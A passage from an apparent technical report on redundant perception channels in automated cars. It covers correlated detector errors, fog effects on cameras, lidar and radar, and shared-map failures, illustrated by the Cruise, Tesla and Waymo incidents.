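The researchers also sorted the images by how uncertain the networks were. The correlation between separately trained networks was about 0.25 for the most uncertain eighth of images and close to 1 for the most confident eighth, so when one network was confidently wrong, the other almost always was too. Some of these images may have the wrong label, which would make any two good networks appear to fail together. But if the pattern holds in cars, and a selector picks the more confident channel, confidence will give little warning of the errors the channels share.

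To make the networks more independent, a penalty during training then discouraged each one from favouring the wrong answer that the other had given. A moderate penalty reduced the correlation on letters to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. A very strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but the average accuracy of the individual networks dropped from 91% to about 72%. In a group of five networks, the strongest penalty left one recognising only 39% of the letters. Lower correlation is of little use to a car if the networks achieve it by making new mistakes.

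Giving the networks different views helped more. The researchers used three-dimensional models of handwritten digits and gave each of five networks a picture from a different angle. Without special training, the average error correlation was about 0.25. Each network was right 70% to 82% of the time, and at least one of the five was right 97% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the 97% would have been practically 100%. Training for independence lowered the correlation to 0.15 but again reduced accuracy.

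Gottschalk and colleagues call these results preliminary and say they don't apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ physically far more than two views of a digit. They also leave open whether training for independence would help with realistic driving tasks. Their networks failed on roughly 10% to 35% of images, so the experiments can't show how closely the very rare failures of a good detector coincide. The experiments do show that independence needs evidence even when the data, design and viewpoint all differ. The researchers estimate that the lowest correlations they measured would reduce the amount of test data needed by a factor of ten at most.

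### Changing the data or the design

Other image experiments suggest that training matters a great deal. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) found that pairs of models' errors coincided less as their training differed more, from new starting weights to a different dataset. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) found that networks of different designs made more errors in common when they relied on more of the same features. But a pair with few features in common could still make similar mistakes, so comparing the networks' internals can't replace counting their joint errors.

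Gottschalk's designs differed by only one layer, so the experiment provides little evidence about designs that differ more. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) compared detectors from different families on 2,000 images from a driving simulator, counting misses, misclassifications and false alarms as errors. YOLOv8n, a small detector, made errors on about 19% of the objects alone. YOLOv8n and another version of YOLO were both wrong on about 15%. When YOLOv8n was paired with FCOS, a detector of a different design, this fell to 8%. The best pair was FCOS and SSD, at 7%, although SSD had the lowest score of the five detectors whose individual scores the study gives.

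Nagao and Machida also added four cameras, mounted 30 or 60 centimetres to either side of the first. With all the cameras feeding YOLOv8n, the joint errors fell to about 10%. Adding one detector of a different design, run on the original camera's images, reduced them to about the same level. The second detector would probably be cheaper for a developer.

These results favour different designs, but less strongly than they appear to. False alarms count as errors, and two detectors rarely report the same nonexistent object, so the joint error rate could be worse if only dangerous misses were counted. The images also come from a single simulated town. A car must also work out which detector is right. When Nagao and Machida combined the detectors by majority vote, the score rose as they added detectors up to the fourth, then fell with the fifth.

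### Camera and lidar on real roads

An engineer may object that all these networks process ordinary images, while channels A and B measure different physical quantities. Real recordings support this objection. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) compared three camera detectors with three lidar detectors on nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore. The camera detectors' performance depended more on a pedestrian's distance and apparent size. The lidar detectors' performance depended more on speed, and they found moving pedestrians more easily. A pedestrian who is hard for one kind of detector to find can therefore be easy for the other.

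Complete driving systems can also differ in ways that support redundancy. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) tested three systems in simulation and found that they made different kinds of errors at different frequencies. A less advanced system could sometimes compensate for a weakness in a more advanced one.

Measuring how often a camera and a lidar detector fail together requires results for the same objects at the same moments. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, provide them. They ran a camera detector called StreamPETR and a lidar detector called TransFusion-L on the nuScenes validation drives, and recorded which of the two found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The correlations and the figures for independent detectors below follow from their results by arithmetic:

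| Distance from the car | Camera detector misses | Lidar detector misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

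Close to the car, the correlation is lower than in any of Gottschalk's experiments without special training. Each sensor also finds objects that the other misses. The camera detector was the only one to find 17% of traffic cones, which are small and return few laser points, but it was the only one to find just 3% of trucks. The lidar detector was the only one to find 24% of trucks.

The camera and lidar detectors' errors are not independent, even within 10 metres. When the camera detector missed an object there, the lidar detector missed it 28% of the time, compared with 16% overall. Farther away, the same objects tend to be hard for both to detect. In one pattern that Cao and colleagues extracted, 82% of distant pedestrians with few laser points were missed by both detectors.

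Joint misses were only about 1.5 times as common as they would be by chance. That is close to the small value of c that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume, but it doesn't justify multiplying failure rates, because c can't be large when miss rates are this high. The camera detector missed 54% of the objects, so c would have been only 1.9 even if it had missed everything that the lidar detector missed. For a car that fails once in 10,000 encounters, c could be far larger. If the correlation of 0.16 still held at that failure rate, the second channel would make the car about six times safer, rather than 10,000 times.

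The data also can't separate the effects of physics from those of training. Detectors for this benchmark normally learn from the same nuScenes training drives and labels, so gaps in those drives may cause some of the correlation. Training the camera detector on drives from Boston and the lidar detector on drives from Singapore, then testing both on a third city, would help show how much.

The miss rates don't mean that a car would hit half of what it meets, because each rate describes a single moment and a moving car gets many more chances to detect the same object. An object also counts as missed if the detector places it too far from its labelled position, which puts cameras at a disadvantage. However, Cao and colleagues didn't examine the effects of weather or lighting, and they didn't count false alarms. The broad pattern held when they substituted weaker detectors, and cars and pedestrians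 differed in the same way on two other driving datasets. Measurements of this kind are still scarce. Cao and colleagues leave radar to future work, and comparable results are hard to find for a camera and a lidar channel that use the same foundation model.

### Where one network becomes the shared cause

Sensors that work on different physical principles protect the car only as long as the software keeps their evidence separate. In early fusion, one network receives data or features from all the sensors and produces a single list of objects. In late fusion, each sensor has its own network, and another program merges the lists. With separate channels, as in the example car, each set of sensors also has its own tracking, prediction and planning.

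Early fusion is popular because it improves accuracy. On nuScenes, the camera detector that Cao and colleagues used scored 55.0 on a standard accuracy scale from 0 to 100, the lidar detector scored 65.5, and the best fusion network scored 72.1. But with a single fusion network, one bad set of weights can cause the car to miss an object that every sensor recorded. Gottschalk and colleagues consider such a network redundant in its sensors, but they do not accept that redundancy as grounds for reducing the testing. The developer has to test the network directly, with all the data this requires.

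A fusion network may also depend on one sensor far more than the hardware diagram suggests. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) found that camera failures did less harm than lidar failures, because fusion networks rely mainly on lidar. The paper's own network still scored 68.3 without the front camera's image. This is reassuring if a camera fails, but it leaves unclear how much the cameras would contribute if the lidar missed a pedestrian.

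Cao and colleagues made this weighting easier to inspect. From the recorded misses, they built a map of how reliable each sensor is at each position around the car, which engineers can check before the car drives. When they gave the map to existing fusion networks, one network's score rose by 1.3 points, while the best network hardly improved. The map showed that the detectors depended more on lidar behind the car than in front, possibly because the rear camera has a wider lens. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* also warns that a sensing capability can be available overall and still be inadequate in one region around the vehicle. But the map is a shared part. If engineers build it from dry-weather recordings, it may steer the network towards the wrong sensor in the rain.

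Late fusion lets engineers test each detector separately, but merging the lists has the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as voting between channels. For example, a program that accepts only objects that both detectors report discards the cones that only the camera detector found. Possenti and colleagues add that a disturbance outside the car, combined with a worn or displaced sensor, can look like ordinary clutter. Fusion may then accept the resulting false or misplaced objects as real. The merged list usually goes to a single tracker and a single predictor.

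### The Cruise bus collision

On 23 March 2023, a driverless robotaxi belonging to Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, hit the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise described the crash as a fender-bender in which nobody was hurt (Associated Press, *GM Cruise recalls 300 robotaxis after crash involving bus*, 2023). Claims Journal (2023) reported moderate damage to the robotaxi.

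According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the bus pulled out from a stop in front of the robotaxi, whose software initially detected both the front and rear sections. As the bus moved into the lane, the rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed, but the software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward with traffic and that the rear section would follow it. By the time the software commanded the robotaxi to brake, a collision was unavoidable.

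The sensors probably worked. Cruise attributes the crash to prediction and mentions no sensor fault, and the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* for the same recall, filed on a form from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists no faulty component. The rear section of the bus was also directly in front of the robotaxi. It was already slowing down, but the software relied on where it expected the hidden front section to go. Extra cameras or lidars would have made little difference if their data had fed the same predictor.

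A software release on 12 January had introduced the error, so it was on the road for ten weeks before it caused a crash. By then, 300 of Cruise's driving systems had the affected software. Cruise installed a correction two days after the collision and said that the fault had caused no other collisions.

Cruise doesn't disclose whether the predictor was a neural network or what data it was trained on, so the crash is evidence about a shared processing stage but isn't firm evidence about shared training. In the example car, channel B has its own predictor, which could have detected that the bus was slowing down. But if both predictors had been trained on drives with few articulated buses, or both assumed that a hidden front section keeps moving, the two channels might have braked equally late.

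### An obstacle detector without training data

A developer can avoid shared training data by adding a detector that doesn't learn. *Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) addresses a weakness of many neural detectors, which decide in one step whether an object is present and what it is. A network that can't tell whether an object is a bicycle or a pedestrian may report nothing, although the car needs to stop for either.

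Bansal and colleagues' design leaves normal driving to a learned system and adds a safety layer containing only software that engineers can fully analyse. The layer groups lidar points into obstacles by their geometry, without classifying them. It runs in parallel with the learned system and overrides it if the learned system misses a dangerous obstacle. They tested the design in a simulator, with Baidu's Apollo software as the learned system, and report that the safety layer protected the car from missed obstacles as long as conditions stayed within specified limits.

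A similar layer might have helped the Cruise robotaxi, because the distance to the back of the bus doesn't depend on a prediction about its front. The layer would have needed a rule to brake when that distance shrank too quickly, even though the main software had detected the bus. Such a rule will sometimes cause braking for a vehicle that is about to move away. The layer also can't predict that a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb, so it can replace only part of a second channel.

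Its main advantage for the example car is that gaps in the training recordings cannot affect it. Fog can still disable it and channel B's lidar at the same time.

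## Weather and light that degrade cameras, lidar and radar together

An obstacle detector that groups lidar points by their geometry needs no training data, but it still depends on laser light reaching the obstacle and returning. Fog scatters much of that light, and the same droplets wash out the camera's picture. The example car can therefore lose both channels in one bank of fog, even if they have separate computers, programs and training drives.

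### One fog, three sensors

Light that travels through fog weakens exponentially:

I = I₀ e^(−αd)

Here I₀ is the light's starting strength, d is the distance, and α, the extinction coefficient, is how strongly the droplets scatter and absorb the light. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which 5% of a lamp's beam remains, so α is about 3 divided by the visibility. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, α is about 0.03 per metre.

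A lidar's light has to cross the fog twice. For an object that fills the beam, the echo also weakens with the square of the distance, so its strength is proportional to e^(−2αR)/R². Suppose the lidar can just detect a pedestrian in a dark coat at 200 metres in clear air. In fog it needs an echo of the same strength, and its new range R follows from

R e^(αR) = 200 metres

In fog with an extinction coefficient of 0.03 per metre, the lidar's maximum range is 48 metres. Doubling the laser's power would add only about 7 metres, compared with 83 metres in clear air.

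For a camera, the trouble is contrast. Droplets scatter daylight into the lens from all directions, and distant objects fade into the same grey as their background. Contrast falls as e^(−αd), with light crossing the fog once. If the pedestrian's coat differs from the background by 30% and the detector needs a difference of 5%, the camera loses her at 60 metres. Fog droplets are much larger than the wavelengths of visible light and of the lidar's infrared beam, so α is nearly the same for both sensors:

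| Visibility | α per metre | Lidar detects the pedestrian up to | Camera detects her up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 0.015 | 70 m | 119 m |
| 100 m | 0.03 | 48 m | 60 m |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 31 m | 30 m |

The assumed contrast and laser range could easily differ for another pedestrian or car, but the same α would still shorten both ranges at the same time.

Droplets close to the lidar also reflect light back to it. Because echoes weaken quickly with distance, a faint cloud three metres away can return more light than a person at 40 metres. Some lidars record several echoes from each pulse, so the software can ignore the first, but this helps only if enough light gets through the droplets to produce a second.

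Radar works far better in fog because its waves, about 4 millimetres long, are hundreds of times larger than a typical fog droplet. Raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength and scatter the waves. Heavy rain of 25 millimetres per hour weakens the signal by roughly 10 decibels per kilometre, enough to cut the range of a 200-metre radar to about 165 metres. Rain also reflects some of the signal back to the radar, and these echoes can mask a weak echo from a pedestrian.

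Radar's weakness is its coarse angular resolution. At a distance of 50 metres, a radar with a resolution of 3 degrees can't distinguish two objects less than 2.6 metres apart, so a pedestrian beside a parked car may appear to be part of the car. The lidar would separate them in clear air, but fog degrades the lidar, so channel B has to rely on the radar just when channel A's cameras are failing too.

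### Weather in the air and weather on the car

The table combines these mechanisms with the environmental faults that Possenti and colleagues catalogue, and separates missed objects from invented ones.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Who loses performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Misses: contrast fades | Misses at a distance, invents nearby | Almost unaffected | Camera and lidar |
| Heavy rain | Misses: drops on the lens cover or blur objects | Misses, and invents some points | Misses weak targets, invents some clutter | All three |
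| Snowfall | Misses: flakes and white ground hide objects and lane lines | Misses, and invents points from flakes | Little affected by dry snow | Camera and lidar |
| Spray behind a lorry | Misses what is behind it | Misses what is behind it, and can invent a solid obstacle | Slightly affected | Camera and lidar |
| Low sun | Misses: glare swamps part of the image | Slightly shorter range from added noise | Unaffected | Mainly the camera |
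| Darkness | Misses beyond the headlights | Unaffected | Unaffected | Camera |
| Dirt | Misses behind the dirty patch | Misses behind the dirty patch | Misses: a wet or muddy cover weakens the signal | All three |
| Ice | Misses, with blur or distortion | Misses, with stray reflections | Misses, especially when the ice is melting | All three |

Lidar is most useful as a backup for a camera in low sun or darkness, and least useful in fog, snow or spray, when radar matters most. But radar loses its advantage when slush covers the front of the car, because water and dirt on the radar's cover weaken its signal. Unlike fog, an hour of driving behind a gritting lorry can therefore degrade all three sensors together and keep them degraded after the weather has cleared.

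Missed obstacles and false detections affect the vote between sensors differently. If the camera misses a stopped van in spray and the lidar reports the spray as an obstacle, the car still brakes, though for the wrong reason. A filter that removes spray from the point cloud reduces false braking but also removes this accidental protection. If the filter deletes the few points from the van along with the spray, both sensors miss the van. Engineers who tune such a filter should check how it affects joint misses as well as false braking.

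### Fog in one encounter out of a hundred

Splitting the failures by weather makes it easy to calculate how much a shared condition raises the chance that both channels fail. Suppose 1% of the example car's hazardous encounters happen in fog. Each channel fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ in clear air and 10⁻² in fog, and the two channels fail independently within each condition.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Each channel fails | Both fail, given the condition | Contribution to the total |
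|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 99% | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Fog | 1% | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| All | 100% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The rate at which both channels fail in the same encounter is about 80 times higher than the 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ obtained by squaring the average failure rate. The excess is the same variance term that explains joint failures in separately written software, with foggy encounters as the difficult inputs.

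The error correlation in this example is only 0.009, but when channel A fails, channel B fails too in about one case in 110, compared with one in 9,100 overall. As in the earlier example with fog, nearly all of the double failures come from the foggy encounters, so the result depends on what changes there:

| Change to the example | Double failures in 100 million encounters |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
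| Both channels become perfect in clear air | 100 |
| Both channels fail half as often in fog | 25 |
| Better radar lets channel B fail in only 1 in 10,000 foggy encounters | 1 |
| A tenth of the fog is dense and causes most of the fog failures | 830 |

In the last row, fog varies in density. Suppose each channel fails in 1 of every 1,000 encounters in thin fog and 91 of every 1,000 in dense fog. The average failure rate in fog is still one in 100, but both channels fail together eight times as often as they would if all fog were alike. Reporting results for "fog" as a single condition therefore probably hides some of the dependence between channels, and developers should break the results down by visibility.

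Test data can hide the problem in the same way. In an introductory example, Werling and colleagues consider a 2-out-of-3 vote among sensors that miss zero, one and two pedestrians, respectively, in 1,000 encounters. The example treats the failures as independent "in this first analysis" and predicts that the vote fails in 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters. This assumption reduces the test data needed by a factor of one hundred.

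Suppose that ten of the 1,000 encounters took place in fog and that all three misses happened there. For the foggy encounters alone, the same estimate, (misses + 1)/(trials + 2), gives miss rates of 1, 2 and 3 in 12. The vote would then fail in about 7% of foggy encounters and in about one of every 1,400 encounters overall, more than 60 times the prediction. Ten foggy encounters are too few to trust either this figure or the lower prediction, so the sensible response is to collect more data in fog.

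### What adverse-weather tests can establish

To collect bad-weather sensor data, researchers can drive in bad weather and label the recordings, or add artificial weather to recordings made on a clear day. According to Possenti and colleagues, public datasets of difficult driving conditions deal mostly with weather. They took their own examples from one of these datasets, Boreas. Artificial weather is cheaper and easier to repeat. Possenti and colleagues review a benchmark by Dong and colleagues that tests three-dimensional object detectors against 27 synthetic corruptions, including weather, sensor noise and misalignment.

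Artificial weather must be the same for every sensor. If a tester adds fog with 100-metre visibility to the camera images but 200-metre visibility to the point cloud, the lidar in the earlier example will detect the pedestrian at 70 metres and the camera at 60. The lidar then appears to cover for the camera, although in real fog with 100-metre visibility it would have been the weaker of the two. Setting both to "moderate" solves this only if the two settings describe the same conditions. FADE, a testing framework that Possenti and colleagues also review, injects camera and lidar faults that come from one environmental condition, which is closer to a proper test of redundancy.

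Even a consistent benchmark usually reports one score for the fused system, and a developer can't calculate from a drop in that score how often two sensors fail together. To find that rate, the developer has to count the objects that both sensors miss in the same recordings, separately for each range of visibility. If the test leaves out weather in which the recording team was unwilling to drive, scores can also overstate how well the system would drive.

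### Tesla's cameras and their alarm

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone to perceive the road, so it has no lidar data to compare with the camera images. Its backup is the driver, but fog that obscures the cameras' view also obscures the driver's. The system is supposed to detect when its view has deteriorated and warn the driver in time to take over.

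In October 2024, after four reported crashes, NHTSA began investigating whether Tesla's FSD system detects and responds appropriately to reduced visibility. It closed this first inquiry on 18 March 2026 and upgraded it to a more advanced investigation. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers to NHTSA also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

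Tesla developed the alarm, which is software that detects degraded vision, because it began to abandon radar in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA doesn't know when Tesla deployed the update or which cars have it. The agency also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, so nine is probably a minimum.

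Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended the removal of radar in a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, arguing that vision had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier. That may well be true on an average drive, but average drives contribute almost nothing to the double failures in the fog calculation. A noisy radar that adds nothing in clear air can still be worth having for the 1% of encounters in fog. Jalopnik overstates the opposite case by claiming that such conditions have little effect on lidar as well. For fog, that contradicts both the attenuation law and Possenti and colleagues.

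Tesla has also said that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates degradation from glare. This could help when the sun saturates part of an image, because sensor data that has been processed less may preserve detail that the finished image loses. The technique can't restore contrast that fog removes before the light reaches the lens.

The second inquiry, an engineering analysis that NHTSA opened on the same day, covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and adds six recent incidents. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, investigators ask how far the system can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all. They also ask how much time passes between an obscurity coming into view, the system recognising it and the driver getting an alert. At 100 km/h, a driver who needs three seconds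 to take over travels 83 metres in that time, so if visibility is 60 metres, a warning that comes after the cameras have lost the road is too late.

In the same letter, NHTSA demands everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title doesn't establish what the engineers concluded. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September for eight of its answers, including those on this document and on photon counting. The answers on detection distances and unrecognised conditions were still due on 12 August.

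Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes a crash on 13 October in which a Tesla drove through a motorway closure and hit a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving engaged, but the article treats the investigation as open. Investigators had not confirmed that the system was active or that poor visibility played any part, so the crash isn't evidence about fog or glare.

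### Waymo and the flooded roads

An automated car can also fail in bad weather that it has detected. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio drove into a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Floodwater from Salado Creek swept it away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). Another empty Waymo had needed rescue from high water in the same city on 4 April.

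Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because their software could let a car "slow and then drive into standing water on higher speed roadways", according to an NHTSA report quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). According to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026), the software had recognised the hazard. If so, the cars needed a rule for when to stop rather than another sensor to detect the water.

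That rule is difficult to write because cameras, lidar and radar observe the water's surface but do not directly measure its depth. A puddle 5 centimetres deep and a flood of 50 centimetres can look alike, and a car that stops for every puddle is of little use in a storm. A map that stores the shape of the dry road can help if the software can work out where the water's edge meets the road. The example car could still drive into a flood that both channels had detected correctly if they used the same faulty rule.

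Waymo's first response relied on information from outside the cars. It tightened the weather limits on its service and changed its maps on the day of the accident, as Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports. It also restricted access to areas where flash floods might occur. Waymo was still developing a full remedy in May. Tesla claims that version 15 of its software is better at avoiding deep standing water, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), but the release notes give no figure for the improvement.

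### Defences and what they depend on

Better radar seems to be the strongest defence against fog. In the calculation, improving channel B's fog performance a hundredfold eliminated 99 of every 100 double failures. The developer can claim that improvement only if the radar detects the pedestrian without help from the lidar, including when she stands still beside a parked car. The developer can test this by running channel B with the lidar disconnected.

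A thermal camera is a useful addition because it detects the heat people give off, so it needs no headlights, and low sun rarely blinds it. It can also see farther than an ordinary camera through some haze and light fog. But dense fog blocks much of the thermal radiation too, and on a hot day a pedestrian may be barely warmer than the wall behind her. Ordinary glass blocks thermal radiation, so the camera needs its own window, which can get dirty like any other.

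Cleaning removes only what is stuck to the car. Reflecting this limit, NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility in its letter to Tesla excludes conditions the car can clear, such as ordinary rain with wipers or darkness with headlights, and includes those it can't, such as airborne dust. A cleaning system can also cause a shared failure. If one tank and one pump supply the nozzles for the cameras and the lidar, a frozen pipe leaves both dirty.

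Slowing down helps in every condition in the table because it reduces the distance at which the car has to detect anything. If the car takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared on a wet road, it needs 91 metres to stop from 100 km/h, but in the 100-metre fog its lidar and camera detect the pedestrian at only 48 and 60 metres. From 70 km/h it needs just under 48 metres, so it can stop in time with either sensor. In the 50-metre fog, the highest speed at which it can do so is about 54 km/h. These speeds leave no margin for a detector that must register an object several times before reporting it. Slowing down also doesn't protect the car from a following driver who can't see it, which is one reason why stopping in the lane is a poor response to fog.

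A car can slow down for poor visibility only if it detects it, so the Tesla investigation is also relevant to cars with more sensors. A system that judges visibility from a camera image has to distinguish an empty road from one where objects are hidden, although both produce an image with few objects in it. Possenti and colleagues point out that sensor fusion can mask the degradation of one sensor without identifying which sensor is affected, so the output may look normal until the last good sensor fails.

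A better check compares what the car detects with what it should detect. If the map shows a large sign 120 metres ahead and the camera detects it only at 50 metres, visibility has probably fallen. If the radar tracks a lorry for three seconds before the camera and lidar detect it, that is a similar warning, and it works on roads without signs. Possenti and colleagues describe a diagnostic method by Jin and colleagues that uses radar as the fault-free reference for the camera and lidar. That is reasonable in fog but not when slush covers the radar. Weather stations and forecasts are unaffected by dirt on the car's sensors, but they can miss a fog bank 200 metres long.

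An assessor should also ask which fog the car can detect. In the example with thin and dense fog, a monitor that detected all the thin fog but none of the dense would detect 90% of foggy encounters and still leave about 828 of the 830 double failures. A monitor that detected only the dense fog, early enough for the car to stop safely, would leave about one. Dense fog is usually easier to detect once the car is inside it, so the deciding test is whether the monitor responds before a car at full speed enters the fog bank.

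## Maps and localization that every channel relies on

A car can identify fog by measuring how close it gets to a mapped road sign before its camera detects the sign, but only if the map is right and the car knows where it is. Both channels of the example car depend on these two conditions all the time.

### How a car finds its place on the map

Many HD maps have a point-cloud layer, a three-dimensional record of kerbs, walls and poles, in addition to lanes, edges, signals and signs. *SceneEdited* (2025) notes that most work on updating maps concerns the lanes and crosswalks, while support for updating the point cloud remains very limited. The two layers of a map can therefore differ in age.

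Satellite positioning usually gives a car's position to within a few metres. Between satellite fixes, the car can use wheel speed and inertial sensors to calculate how far it has moved and turned. This is called dead reckoning, and its errors accumulate with distance. The car matches its lidar or camera data against the map to reach centimetre accuracy.

*Robust Localization for Autonomous Vehicles in Highway Scenes* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes how Bot Auto's self-driving trucks locate themselves on Texas motorways. The trucks carry two maps built from lidar data from earlier drives. One divides space into cubes 0.8 metres wide and stores the average position and spread of the lidar points in each. The other divides the road surface into 12.5-centimetre squares and stores how strongly each reflects laser light, which makes painted lines stand out.

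Inertial sensors predict the truck's position 100 times a second. Ten times a second, the software tries 8,000 candidate positions and headings around the prediction and checks how well the latest lidar points fit both maps at each one. In simplified form, every point lowers a candidate's score by

(distance from the stored average / stored spread)²

A point that lies 20 centimetres off adds 16 to the mismatch score if it belongs to a concrete barrier with a spread of 5 centimetres, but only 0.25 if it belongs to long grass with a spread of 40 centimetres. The barrier therefore constrains the position estimate far more. The candidate positions extend only half a metre to either side of the predicted one, so if the prediction is off by more than that, the true position isn't among them.

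Cheng and colleagues require localization to be accurate to within 20 centimetres sideways, 50 centimetres lengthways and 0.3 degrees in heading. A heading error of 0.3 degrees shifts the estimated position of a vehicle 100 metres ahead by half a metre, which can place it in the wrong lane.

### Three routes to the same mistake

The simplest shared error is a map that is wrong or out of date. Accurate localization doesn't help, because the car will still follow the lane shown on the map, even if the real lane is elsewhere.

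An error in the position estimate can also affect both channels. Each channel of the example car has its own localization program, but both programs may use the same satellite receiver and inertial sensors, and both use the same map. Suppose the lane is 3.5 metres wide, the car is 2 metres wide, and both programs place the car half a metre to the left of its true position. Whichever channel is driving steers towards its calculated lane centre, so the car travels half a metre too far to the right. A motorcyclist ahead is riding close to the left-hand line, with her right handlebar 30 centimetres inside the lane.

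| | True value | Channel A calculates | Channel B calculates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's distance from the middle of the lane | 0.5 m to the right | 0 | 0 |
| Gap between the car and the right-hand line | 0.25 m | 0.75 m | 0.75 m |
| Position of the motorcyclist's handlebar | 0.3 m inside the lane | 0.2 m outside | 0.2 m outside |
| Sideways gap between the car and the handlebar | 0.95 m | 0.95 m | 0.95 m |

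The channels agree in every row, so comparing them reveals no errors. Both place the motorcyclist in the next lane, and neither keeps a following distance behind her. The last row is correct because the sensors measure that gap without using the map.

The car could also measure its distance from the lane line directly. If the camera detects the right-hand line at 0.25 metres and the map puts it at 0.75, the car's estimated position could be wrong, road crews could have repainted the line since it was mapped, or there could be a calibration or timing fault. The check can justify slowing down, but it doesn't show which of these caused the mismatch.

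The third way a shared map can make both channels fail is through perception. To save computing time and avoid false alarms, software can discard lidar points that lie outside the mapped road, or look for a traffic light only where the map shows one. If both channels do this with the same map, they can both discard an obstacle that every sensor has recorded. Software that learns to use a map can also learn to ignore sensor data that the map doesn't support, even without an explicit rule. *NavMapFusion* (2025), which combines live sensor data with a simple navigation map, sometimes leaves out parts of the road that the sensors detect but the map lacks.

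### The telephone pole in Phoenix

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo robotaxi without passengers hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix, injuring no one. According to The Robot Report, the car was moving at 8 mph, and yellow stripes along both sides of the alley marked the path for vehicles.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

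- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

The first condition concerns the map, and the second concerns the software's part in the crash. The car had given the pole a score, so it had detected it, and another lidar would have made little difference. Waymo corrected the two conditions separately. Between 29 May and 3 June, it installed new software in all affected vehicles to improve their response to poles. It also added hard road edges near poles to the map, and every affected vehicle was using the corrected version by 6 June. The recall covered 672 vehicles.

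Because the collision needed all four conditions, either correction should have been enough to prevent this particular crash. Waymo applied the recall to the combination of software and map, and gave no cause in the report's field for one. *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a blog post on automated-vehicle safety, infers that the map made the pole's location look like a safe place to pull over. That is plausible, but it isn't in the recall report. The post also asks how the low damage score got through peer review, simulation and road testing, which the recall report doesn't explain.

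In the example car, channel B would have prevented the crash only if it had scored the pole differently or stopped for any solid object in its path. A second channel with the same map and scoring rule would also have let the car hit the pole.

### Old maps and undetected changes

How often a car encounters an outdated map depends on which changes are counted. *Trust, but Verify* (2022) used five months of fleet data from several cities, divided into tiles of 30 by 30 metres. The share of tiles where lane geometry or a crosswalk changed ranged from fewer than 1 in 1,000 in one city to almost 7 in 1,000 in another. The chance that a car was on a changed tile at a given moment was about 5.5 in 100,000. At that rate, a car would cross a changed tile roughly every 540 kilometres.

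*PGU-Decoder* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AutoNavi, a Chinese navigation and lane-level map, updates about 10% of the country's road network each year. The share of roads that changed may be lower, because an update may correct an old mistake or add detail on a road that hasn't changed. Automation has let AutoNavi update its map hourly instead of weekly, so a known change is missing from the map for less time, but somebody still has to discover the change first.

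Even at the lower rate, outdated maps could cause most of the example car's double failures. Of 100 million hazardous encounters, about 5,500 would happen on changed tiles. If the outdated map misled both channels in only one in 100 of these, it would cause 55 double failures, compared with the one expected from independent channels. The true figure could well be higher, because roads under construction are probably more hazardous than average.

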